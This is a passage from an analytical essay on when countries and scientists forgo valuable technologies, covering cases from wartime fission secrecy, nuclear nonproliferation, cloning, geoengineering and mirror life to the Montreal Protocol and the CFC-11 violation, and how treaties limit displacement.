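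Within days, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The French publications may have hurried them, but German scientists knew enough to measure the neutrons themselves. Joliot-Curie's agreement to stop publishing would probably have delayed the German work by months at most. The episode also shows that one capable team can make everyone else's voluntary silence useless by continuing to publish.

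American secrecy became much more effective in 1940. In June, two physicists in California published their discovery of the first element heavier than uranium, and British scientists objected. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to review papers on uranium before publication, and most authors agreed to hold theirs back. The policy was easier to maintain because Germany had occupied Paris and broken up Joliot-Curie's team.

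Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists obtained a misleading result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, but they might have caught their mistake if Fermi had published his measurement.

### Flyorov's inference from the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build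 one.

His reasoning was sound, but its strength depended on what else could have caused the silence. Suppose he initially thought a secret American project was 20% likely, and that such a project would produce this silence 90% of the time. If the silence was only 10% likely without a project, his estimate should have risen to 69%. But the war had also moved many physicists into other work, such as radar. If that made the silence 50% likely even without a project, his estimate should have risen only to 31%. This explanation was less convincing, however, because one subject had disappeared while others continued.

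The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in September 1942. Flyorov's letter probably wasn't the main reason, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since 1941. His letter still shows how secrecy can reveal a project. American censorship hid the methods and measurements, which a rival would have found most useful, but the sudden lack of fission papers let Flyorov guess that the project existed. He would have had less to notice if harmless fission papers had continued to appear.

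### Showing that work has stopped

A country may stop publishing research because it has ended the work or because it is hiding it, so a lack of publications alone doesn't prove that the work has ended. Flyorov was right to suspect a hidden programme, but the Soviet officials who suspected one after 1969 were wrong.

The United States let reporters watch it dispose of its biological weapons, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Their leader, Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. He had some reason to, since the visitors could not learn from an empty military building what was happening in universities and companies. The exemption for research into offensive methods would have made even a thorough visit hard to interpret. Inspectors checking an abandoned nuclear weapons programme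 can look for uranium and plutonium, which are easier to account for than microbes.

Where the scientists went might have been better evidence of whether a programme had closed. Flyorov had noticed that leading physicists were missing from the journals. After a real closure, former weapons scientists should reappear in ordinary research, where foreign colleagues can meet them and examine their work. This evidence is still imperfect, because Biopreparat used civilian science as cover for weapons research.

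American officials could have improved their credibility by ending the deception before Nixon's announcement, and they would have given up almost nothing by doing so. But better evidence would still have had to reach Soviet leaders through intelligence officers and generals, some of whom had budgets to protect. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had more to gain if Soviet leaders stayed suspicious than if they saw proof that the Americans had stopped.

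## When other countries stop as well

The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. In the 1950s, however, both countries dropped radiological weapons, and the end of the American programme was one reason the Soviet one faded. There are four main ways a restriction can lead other countries to do less.

Other governments may copy the restriction. A country's withdrawal may convince its rivals that the technology is worth less than they thought. Countries that relied on the leader's papers, equipment and training may find they can't get much further alone. Or scientists in many countries may share a norm against the work, so that a researcher who breaks it loses funding, colleagues and places to publish.

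These effects are easy to overstate. Countries that stop at about the same time may be reacting to the same accident or bad economics rather than to one another. Abandoning a useless technology is also weak evidence that one country influenced another.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Iraq and Egypt, though the evidence for Egypt's is weaker. Three of these countries tested prototypes, but there is no evidence that any country deployed the weapons.

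The Soviet radiological weapons programme began in 1947 and lasted about ten years. Reports that the Americans were working on such weapons were a main reason for starting it, and Potter and colleagues list the end of the American programme among the reasons it declined. The Americans stopped mainly because the money went to chemical and nuclear weapons instead. They knew very little about the Soviet work and did not realise that stopping would remove one of the Soviet motives for it.

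A withdrawal is also evidence about whether the technology is useful. Suppose Soviet planners thought there was a 50% chance that radiological weapons were worth having. If the Americans were 80% likely to abandon a useless weapon and 20% likely to abandon a useful one, the planners should have lowered their estimate to 20% when the American programme closed. If they had believed that the Americans stopped for moral reasons, which would apply equally to useful and useless weapons, they would have learned nothing about whether the weapon was useful. A rival may therefore find a withdrawal on military grounds more persuasive than one on principle.

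Radiological weapons were feasible, but few generals wanted them. The Americans chose tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity about every 115 days, so a stockpile would keep only about 11% of its strength after a year. Making it also used reactors that the government needed for plutonium. Kaplan's interview with the study's researchers, also titled *Death Dust*, reports that the Soviet programme had lost its senior advocates by 1958. Both countries had better weapons by then, so they had little reason to pursue radiological ones. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, tested three prototypes in the 1980s, so the earlier withdrawals had not created a norm strong enough to deter a country with fewer alternatives.

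### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Many more governments wanted nuclear weapons than acquired them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, while other counts go up to 38. Seventeen launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine nuclear-armed countries.

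The share of countries that gave up on nuclear weapons depends on whether the count includes those that only explored the idea. Of Bleek's 31 countries, 22 (71%) have no nuclear weapons today, but 14 of those never got beyond exploring. Of the 17 that launched a programme, eight (47%) gave it up or dismantled what they had built. The common claim that countries abandoned most nuclear programmes is true only if it includes programmes they merely considered. According to the publisher's summary of Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday*, roughly three times as many countries gave up as kept their arsenals, a figure that must also rest on a broad count.

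Eight out of 17 is still far more restraint than experts expected. According to van der Meer's *Not That Bad* (2023), forecasters in the early Cold War predicted 20 to 25 nuclear powers within a few decades, often including Sweden, West Germany and Japan. Many assumed that a country able to build the bomb would want it.

Sweden could have built a nuclear weapon by the late 1950s, and its leaders seriously considered doing so. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, explains why it formally stopped pursuing one in 1968. A small arsenal might have drawn the country into a war instead of deterring one, the program would have taken money from the welfare state, and the governing Social Democrats risked splitting over the issue. None of these reasons depended on another country's restraint. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory by 1995. It was less tempted to keep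 them than the size of the arsenal suggests, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

Van der Meer gives much of the credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, and to the norm that grew up around it, though he allows that cost and technical difficulty also mattered. The treaty was weak at first. France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out of it, according to the history website Bunk. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) emphasises how the United States and the Soviet Union blocked other countries' routes to the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped under heavy American pressure, so their decisions are better evidence of an ally's power than of imitation.

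A statistical study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that international rules against proliferation discourage countries from starting a nuclear weapons programme but make those that have already started less likely to stop. It also finds that countries with the technical ability to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, and more likely to give up the attempt because they can restart easily if they keep that ability. Some of the countries that stopped were therefore keeping the option of building a bomb later.

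Argentina and Brazil are the clearest case of one country's restraint making another's easier. Each had worried about the other's nuclear work, and in 1990 and 1991 they renounced nuclear weapons together. Such programmes are unlikely to be displaced in the usual sense, because a government wants a bomb for its own use. When Sweden decided not to build a bomb, no other country could profit by supplying one instead. But a Swedish bomb would have given Sweden's neighbours a reason to want their own.

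### Human reproductive cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. To clone a person, scientists would replace the nucleus of a human egg with one from a body cell and implant the resulting embryo. Therapeutic cloning uses such embryos as a source of stem cells instead of implanting them.

Governments quickly copied one another's bans on reproductive cloning. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol against it in 1998. In 2003 an international network of 63 science academies asked for a worldwide ban but insisted that therapeutic cloning should remain legal, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. Some governments wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, which made a treaty impossible, so the United Nations adopted a declaration in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human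 cloning* points out that the declaration is not legally binding and that its wording lets countries interpret it differently.

Critics expected the bans to move the work to other countries. BioEdge quoted Alison Murdoch, whose team at Newcastle University had cloned a short-lived human embryo, as warning that an outright ban "may send those scientists who want do that kind of research" to unregulated countries. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counted only about 46 countries with formal bans, fewer than a quarter of the world's total. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* reported that researchers in South America and Asia were developing techniques that could be used for reproductive cloning.

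Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child since then. Clonaid, a company tied to a religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never produced proof. Most countries had no ban when Murdoch's warning appeared, so laws alone can't explain why the work did not move to one of them. Scientists' shared opposition probably mattered more. A doctor who cloned a baby in an unregulated country would still have needed skilled embryologists and would have found it hard to work anywhere else afterwards.

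The technique was also dangerous, which would have discouraged most doctors even without a norm against it. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes developmental abnormalities in cloned animals as a main reason for medical opposition. Chinese scientists who announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Human cloning is probably possible, but it would cause so many failed pregnancies that few parents or doctors would accept it.

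Few people want human cloning, either. *The global governance of human cloning* records that supporters appealed to reproductive freedom and the treatment of infertility, but other treatments already help most infertile couples. Companies do clone pets and horses for paying owners, so there is demand for cloning where people tolerate the failures. Embryo editing will test the norm more severely, because parents may want the result badly enough for companies to look for permissive countries.

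### Outdoor experiments in reflecting sunlight

Fine particles high in the atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so, which shows that the basic idea works. Scientists know much less about the side effects of doing this deliberately for decades, which could include damage to the ozone layer and changes in rainfall.

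Climate scientists once avoided even theoretical work on geoengineering. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), because most regarded the subject as taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in a journal article that the idea deserved research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. A norm held by a small profession can weaken quickly when one of its most respected members disagrees with it.

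Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. British researchers announced a project called SPICE in 2011, postponed its outdoor test within weeks and cancelled the test in 2012. More than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it, but the lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent application. For its SCoPEx project, Harvard University planned a flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test equipment without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups objected, as did the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

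Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and 10 to 30 for SPICE. These are rough judgements, since he spent only a few hours researching each case, but the timing supports his ranking. SCoPEx's American team, from Harvard, could not escape opposition by flying in Sweden, because its opponents also worked across borders.

The norm restrained people outside universities much less. An independent researcher made small, unannounced releases in Britain in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 the American company Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban in January 2023, and the company then launched from the United States. These releases had almost no effect on the climate and yielded little knowledge, since the British researcher did not try to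 measure what happened to the air. By discouraging university experiments, opponents may have left the outdoor work to less careful people, as critics of restrictions often predict, although the quantities were so small that the harm was negligible.

Private funding has since increased. Make Sunsets had raised about $750,000 by 2023. In October 2025 Stardust Solutions, a company with American and Israeli operations, announced it had raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle. The company said outdoor tests could begin in 2026 and that it would cool the planet only if governments asked it to. In May 2025 Britain's government research agency, ARIA, also announced a programme of about £57 million that included small outdoor experiments.

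These developments suggest that restraint on research is weakening, though not yet restraint on use. Stardust has no obvious customer until a government decides to buy. Some authorities are becoming stricter. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025, and Florida made releases like the company's a crime that year. But Stardust can raise money in one country and test in another, so a state ban alone is unlikely to stop it.

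### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

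The group asked researchers not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work. Some members were giving up their own projects, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell. Her decision to stop made the warning more credible, because the restriction she recommended applied to her own work.

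The call has no legal force. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to put it into practice but disagreed about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could produce them more cheaply, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Drexler expected the same problem with a ban on nanotechnology.

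No laboratory has announced a mirror cell, and the scientists who issued the warning thought one was at least ten years away. It is too early to say that their restraint has worked, because nobody could have built the organism in the meantime. The incentive to build one may also stay weak, since chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living cell. The case differs usefully from most others because researchers tried to establish the norm before companies had invested much money or any country had a lead to protect.

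### Nuclear power

Nuclear power clearly worked, and many countries wanted it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors as a result of a plan that Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced in 1974, after the oil crisis. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and had shut its four plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new plants, and Germany decided to close its remaining reactors. It had closed them all by April 2023.

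The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria among the countries that reduced their nuclear ambitions after Chernobyl. These governments were reacting to the same accident as Italy rather than copying its decision. The French programme began 13 years before the Italian vote, so it was not displaced from Italy. Italy has since bought a lot of French electricity, so its ban may have led some French plants to generate more than they otherwise would have.

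Public fear is also only part of the explanation. Apart from two reactors in Georgia begun in 2013, the United States has completed no reactor begun after 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Germany started building no reactors after 1982, four years before Chernobyl. Costs had already risen sharply. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

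Cost and public concern are hard to separate because safety rules caused some of the increase in costs. Changes to the rules during construction were especially expensive, since builders had to redo finished work. AI Impacts could not determine whether opponents of nuclear power had intended to raise costs or regulators had lacked a reason to keep them down. South Korea built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so high costs were not inevitable.

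American restrictions may have slowed research abroad as well. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovation depends on a few clusters of experts, which usually do not move abroad when regulation destroys them. It notes that a recent Chinese molten salt reactor follows an experiment that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. If the Americans had continued, China might have had a much better design to copy. But another Chinese reactor follows a German one that ran until 1988, and cheap gas and slower growth in electricity use also reduced the incentive to develop new designs. The American slowdown probably deprived other countries of some research, though it did not stop China or South Korea from building reactors.

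Not all of the withdrawals have lasted. Coda Story reports that Italy's government now argues that changes in technology and energy supply justify reconsidering the referendums. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, the same month Taiwan closed its last reactor.

### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the United States began developing its own supersonic airliner the next year, largely to compete. Congress ended funding for the American aircraft in 1971 after a campaign against its cost, noise and possible effect on the ozone layer. Britain and France carried on, and Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months.

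The European and Soviet programmes had begun long before Congress acted, so they were not a response to its decision. Nobody took up the larger aircraft the Americans had abandoned. If the American withdrawal had opened a profitable market, Concorde should have filled it, but only British Airways and Air France ever operated their own Concordes in regular service.

American noise limits shrank the market for supersonic airliners. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms, which closed coast-to-coast routes. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde that January, before the ban took effect. They may have expected the ban, since regulators had proposed it in 1970, but Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. The aircraft was feasible and some passengers loved it, but too few could pay enough to cover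 its development cost.

The case is therefore weak evidence about whether countries can resist a valuable technology, but it does show how restricting use in one large market can discourage production elsewhere. That effect may now be reversing. The American company Boom flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

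### What AI Impacts' value estimates measure

AI Impacts has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, reflecting sunlight, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also made rough estimates of how much was at stake.

| Case | Estimated value forgone | What a single actor might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
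| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Part of the saving on electricity |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Unclear |

The figures in AI Impacts' list of cases are order-of-magnitude estimates. A large country would capture only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit of sunlight reflection. A coastal city could protect itself for a similar price by building sea walls, and an oil company would gain little after allowing for the public reaction. The incentives these actors resisted were worth billions of dollars at most, not trillions.

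The estimate of how much nuclear power could save the United States depends heavily on its assumptions. AI Impacts takes a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear electricity and attributes 80% of it, or $120, to construction. At South Korean construction costs, the $120 would fall to $30, and the total to $60. AI Impacts then assumes that nuclear power could be $20 cheaper than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the country would save $16 billion a year. But the direct saving would be close to zero compared with natural gas, which has replaced much of America's coal. Most of the remaining benefit would come from cleaner air and lower carbon emissions, which an electricity company can't sell.

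Germany is a stronger case because economists could compare the plants it closed with what replaced them. AI Impacts cites their estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, while avoiding only about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk. German voters and politicians knowingly accepted higher electricity costs, so the country was giving up something useful, whether or not that was wise.

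Vaccine makers had less reason to break the rules. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier, and an unauthorised trial could have destroyed either company. Russia and China did approve COVID-19 vaccines before Western regulators, without waiting for the usual large trials. AI Impacts argues that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. That is fair for China's main vaccines. Russia reported more than 90% effectiveness for its own, but outside scientists questioned the data. Neither country used challenge trials to get ahead. Britain ran the first one for COVID-19 in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

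These cases show that ordinary institutions, such as ethics boards and safety regulators, can block something valuable for decades, though the cases can't show how often restraint fails. Regulators take the blame for approving a disaster but get little credit for approving a success, so they have a strong reason to refuse.

### Japan's guns and the American warships

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Tokugawa Japan the most famous example of a country that renounced a weapon. According to the popular account, Japan had some of the world's best firearms in the sixteenth century, then returned to the sword for more than two hundred years because its warriors despised guns. The guns did work, and commanders had wanted them badly during the civil wars.

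The restrictions were narrower than a ban. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, controlled gunmakers through licences and official orders. Hoffman objects that the shoguns and the lords kept their own guns. The historian David Howell adds that many farmers had guns too, which they used with official permission to hunt and to drive wild boar and deer from their crops.

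Restraint was easy for Japan to maintain without a serious rival at home or abroad. It had no visible effect on other countries. European armies neither bought more guns because Japan bought fewer nor slowed down, so both the displacement rate and the worldwide delay were about zero.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, two of them steam-powered. He returned with a larger fleet the next year, and Japan signed a treaty opening two ports. The gun controls were at most a minor cause of this humiliation. Steam warships and naval guns that fired explosive shells were nineteenth-century inventions, and Japan could not have sunk Perry's ships with more matchlocks. Peace and isolation had done more than the gun laws to keep Japan out of the competition that produced these newer weapons.

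Japan's rulers had also seen the danger before Perry arrived. News of Britain's defeat of China in 1842 had alarmed them, and the domain of Saga was already casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch book. But they changed policy much faster once Perry's warships appeared. The shogunate had forbidden the lords to build large ships since 1635, and it lifted that ban within months of his first visit.

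## How international agreements limit displacement

Japan's gun controls applied only in Japan and gave foreign armies no reason to change. An international agreement can limit displacement by applying the same restriction in the countries where the work might otherwise go. It has to include enough of the countries capable of the work and make joining more beneficial than staying out. Members must also detect violations early and respond strongly enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

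The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract countries, get them to comply and require large cuts. An agreement can easily meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. Nearly every country joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention and complied with it, because it did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts from some richer countries. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was about 30% above its target in 2005.

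The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next agreement unless the other members gave it a generous limit, so in practice it set its own penalty.

### How many others must join before joining pays

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model five identical countries that each choose between their own gain and a shared benefit. The choice could be whether to stop making a harmful chemical. Each country that stops gives all five countries, including itself, 2 points. A country that continues earns 5 points for itself. Each country is therefore 3 points better off continuing, whatever the others do, even though all five would be better off if everyone stopped.

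Now suppose that a country gains 3 points from each partner it trades with freely. Suppose also that countries in the agreement put tariffs on those outside, which retaliate, and that trade between the two groups is then worth 0 points.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

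In an example with five countries, tariffs end trade between those that join an agreement to give up a chemical and those that don't. Each country gets 2 points for every country that gives up the chemical, including itself, 3 points for each trading partner, and 5 points if it keeps the chemical. If three others have joined, a country gets 17 points by joining (8 from the four countries that have given up the chemical and 9 from its three trading partners) and 14 by staying out (5 from the chemical, 6 from the three countries that have given it up and 3 from its one remaining partner). If only two others have joined, it gets 12 points by joining and 15 by staying out. Without the tariffs, staying out would be better however many others had joined.

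Let N be the number of countries, g what a country gains by continuing, and t what it loses for each partner behind a tariff. Joining pays once the number of others that have joined is greater than

(N − 1)/2 + g/(2t)

In the example, the threshold is 2 + 0.5, or 2.5. If free trade were worth only 1 point per partner, the threshold would be 3.5, and a country would join only if all four others joined. The threshold is always more than half of the other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining will stay out. Every country may then stay out of an agreement that would benefit them all.

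Negotiators can reduce this risk by writing a treaty that binds nobody until enough countries have signed. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. When trade was worth little and any one player could impose the tariff game on the group, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half cooperated successfully. When the tariff game needed four votes and those voters were held to their choice, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded.

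Countries differ in size and in what they can make, so which countries join a treaty may matter more than how many. Cooperation is also harder on some problems than on others. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray makers had cheap replacements, so they had little reason to move abroad. But the ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or cleaning fluids, and as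 these uses grew, world CFC production began to rise again in the 1980s. Most of that growth would have happened even without the American ban.

In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Members therefore knew that the agreement would cover most of the market when their obligations began in 1989.

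The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that closes a factory making 100 tonnes of CFCs and imports 100 tonnes instead has not reduced its consumption. Members also agreed to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that this meant a company could not move to a non-member country and keep selling to its old customers.

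Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. Experts judged this impractical, and the members never adopted it. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the other trade restrictions because the threat was enough. He and Dannenberg cite research by Wagner, which found that, because of the trade rules, early ratifications led other countries to ratify, as the model predicts.

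Trade penalties would have been less effective against China and India, which had large home markets and could have made their own CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007.

Ozone was also an easier problem than most. The public understood the risk of skin cancer, and some influential countries stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if they acted alone. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the protocol created a new market for them as it closed the old one. The United States would probably have cut its use further even without a treaty. The treaty probably made more difference in countries that would otherwise have taken over the CFC business that others gave up.

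Every United Nations member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. Under it, rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996, and the rest of the world was due to finish by 2010. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, a review of research on environmental damage that moves elsewhere, cites the protocol as an example of broad cooperation reducing this displacement.

### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

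A few years after the worldwide ban, somebody began making CFC-11 again. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that world emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year above their 2002–2012 average. *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA), describes this as a 25% rise, to about 59,000 tonnes a year. But if 13,000 tonnes was a 25% rise, the new total would be about 65,000 tonnes, so the agency probably mixed up metric and American tons.

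Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped researchers find the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. When the wind came from eastern China, it carried more CFC-11 than before. The researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution had travelled to the stations. They estimate in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. NOAA attributes at least 40–60% of the global increase to the region.

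World CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Eastern China's fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the violation. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, suggest that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* attributes 60% of the global fall to eastern China. The rest of the fall probably occurred in places the monitoring stations do not cover.

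The violation will have effects for decades, because much of the new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which releases it slowly. Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in storage in 2019 than before 2013, which is about twice the world's CFC-11 emissions in 2019.

CFC-11 was illegal for such uses everywhere, so this was not displacement from one country's ban. But a restriction on HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced CFCs in foam, may have contributed. In 2013 developing countries had to stop increasing their use of HCFCs. If that made HCFCs more expensive, some factories had a stronger reason to buy CFC-11.

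It took about five years to detect the CFC-11 emissions and another year to find their main source. That was soon enough for a gas that does its damage slowly, but it would be much too late for a weapon that a country could finish in two years. It is also difficult to tell illegal production from leaks because, as *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* points out, nobody knows exactly how fast old refrigerators and foam leak. Factories are also still allowed to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. Carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, has a similar exemption. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes of it a year, more than a decade after the ban on uses that let it escape.

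### Inspections and security guarantees for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set different rules for different members because some already had nuclear weapons. It let the five countries that had tested one before 1967 keep their arsenals, while all other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

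The United States had proposed a more ambitious arrangement in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop weapons from spreading further.

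The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear plants and compares their records with the material it finds. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. This works only at plants the inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger, optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work.

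Detecting a violation does not help much if nobody has an acceptable way to respond. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declarations. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An attack might have stopped the program, but it would have risked a war that devastated South Korea. Force can also make inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

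Security guarantees limit displacement by giving countries less reason to want their own nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but the United States had promised to defend both countries. South Korea began its weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country, which suggests that the promise matters most when the protected country believes it. Ukraine received much weaker assurances in 1994 in return for giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, which signed those assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Other governments now have more reason to doubt assurances that do not commit anyone to fight.

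President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There were four then and there are nine now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. North Korea is the only country that has joined, left and then built a bomb. This record may overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to sign. Kennedy also had a reason to emphasise the danger, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The treaty, alliances and export controls on nuclear equipment probably all reduced the number of nuclear powers, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

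### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

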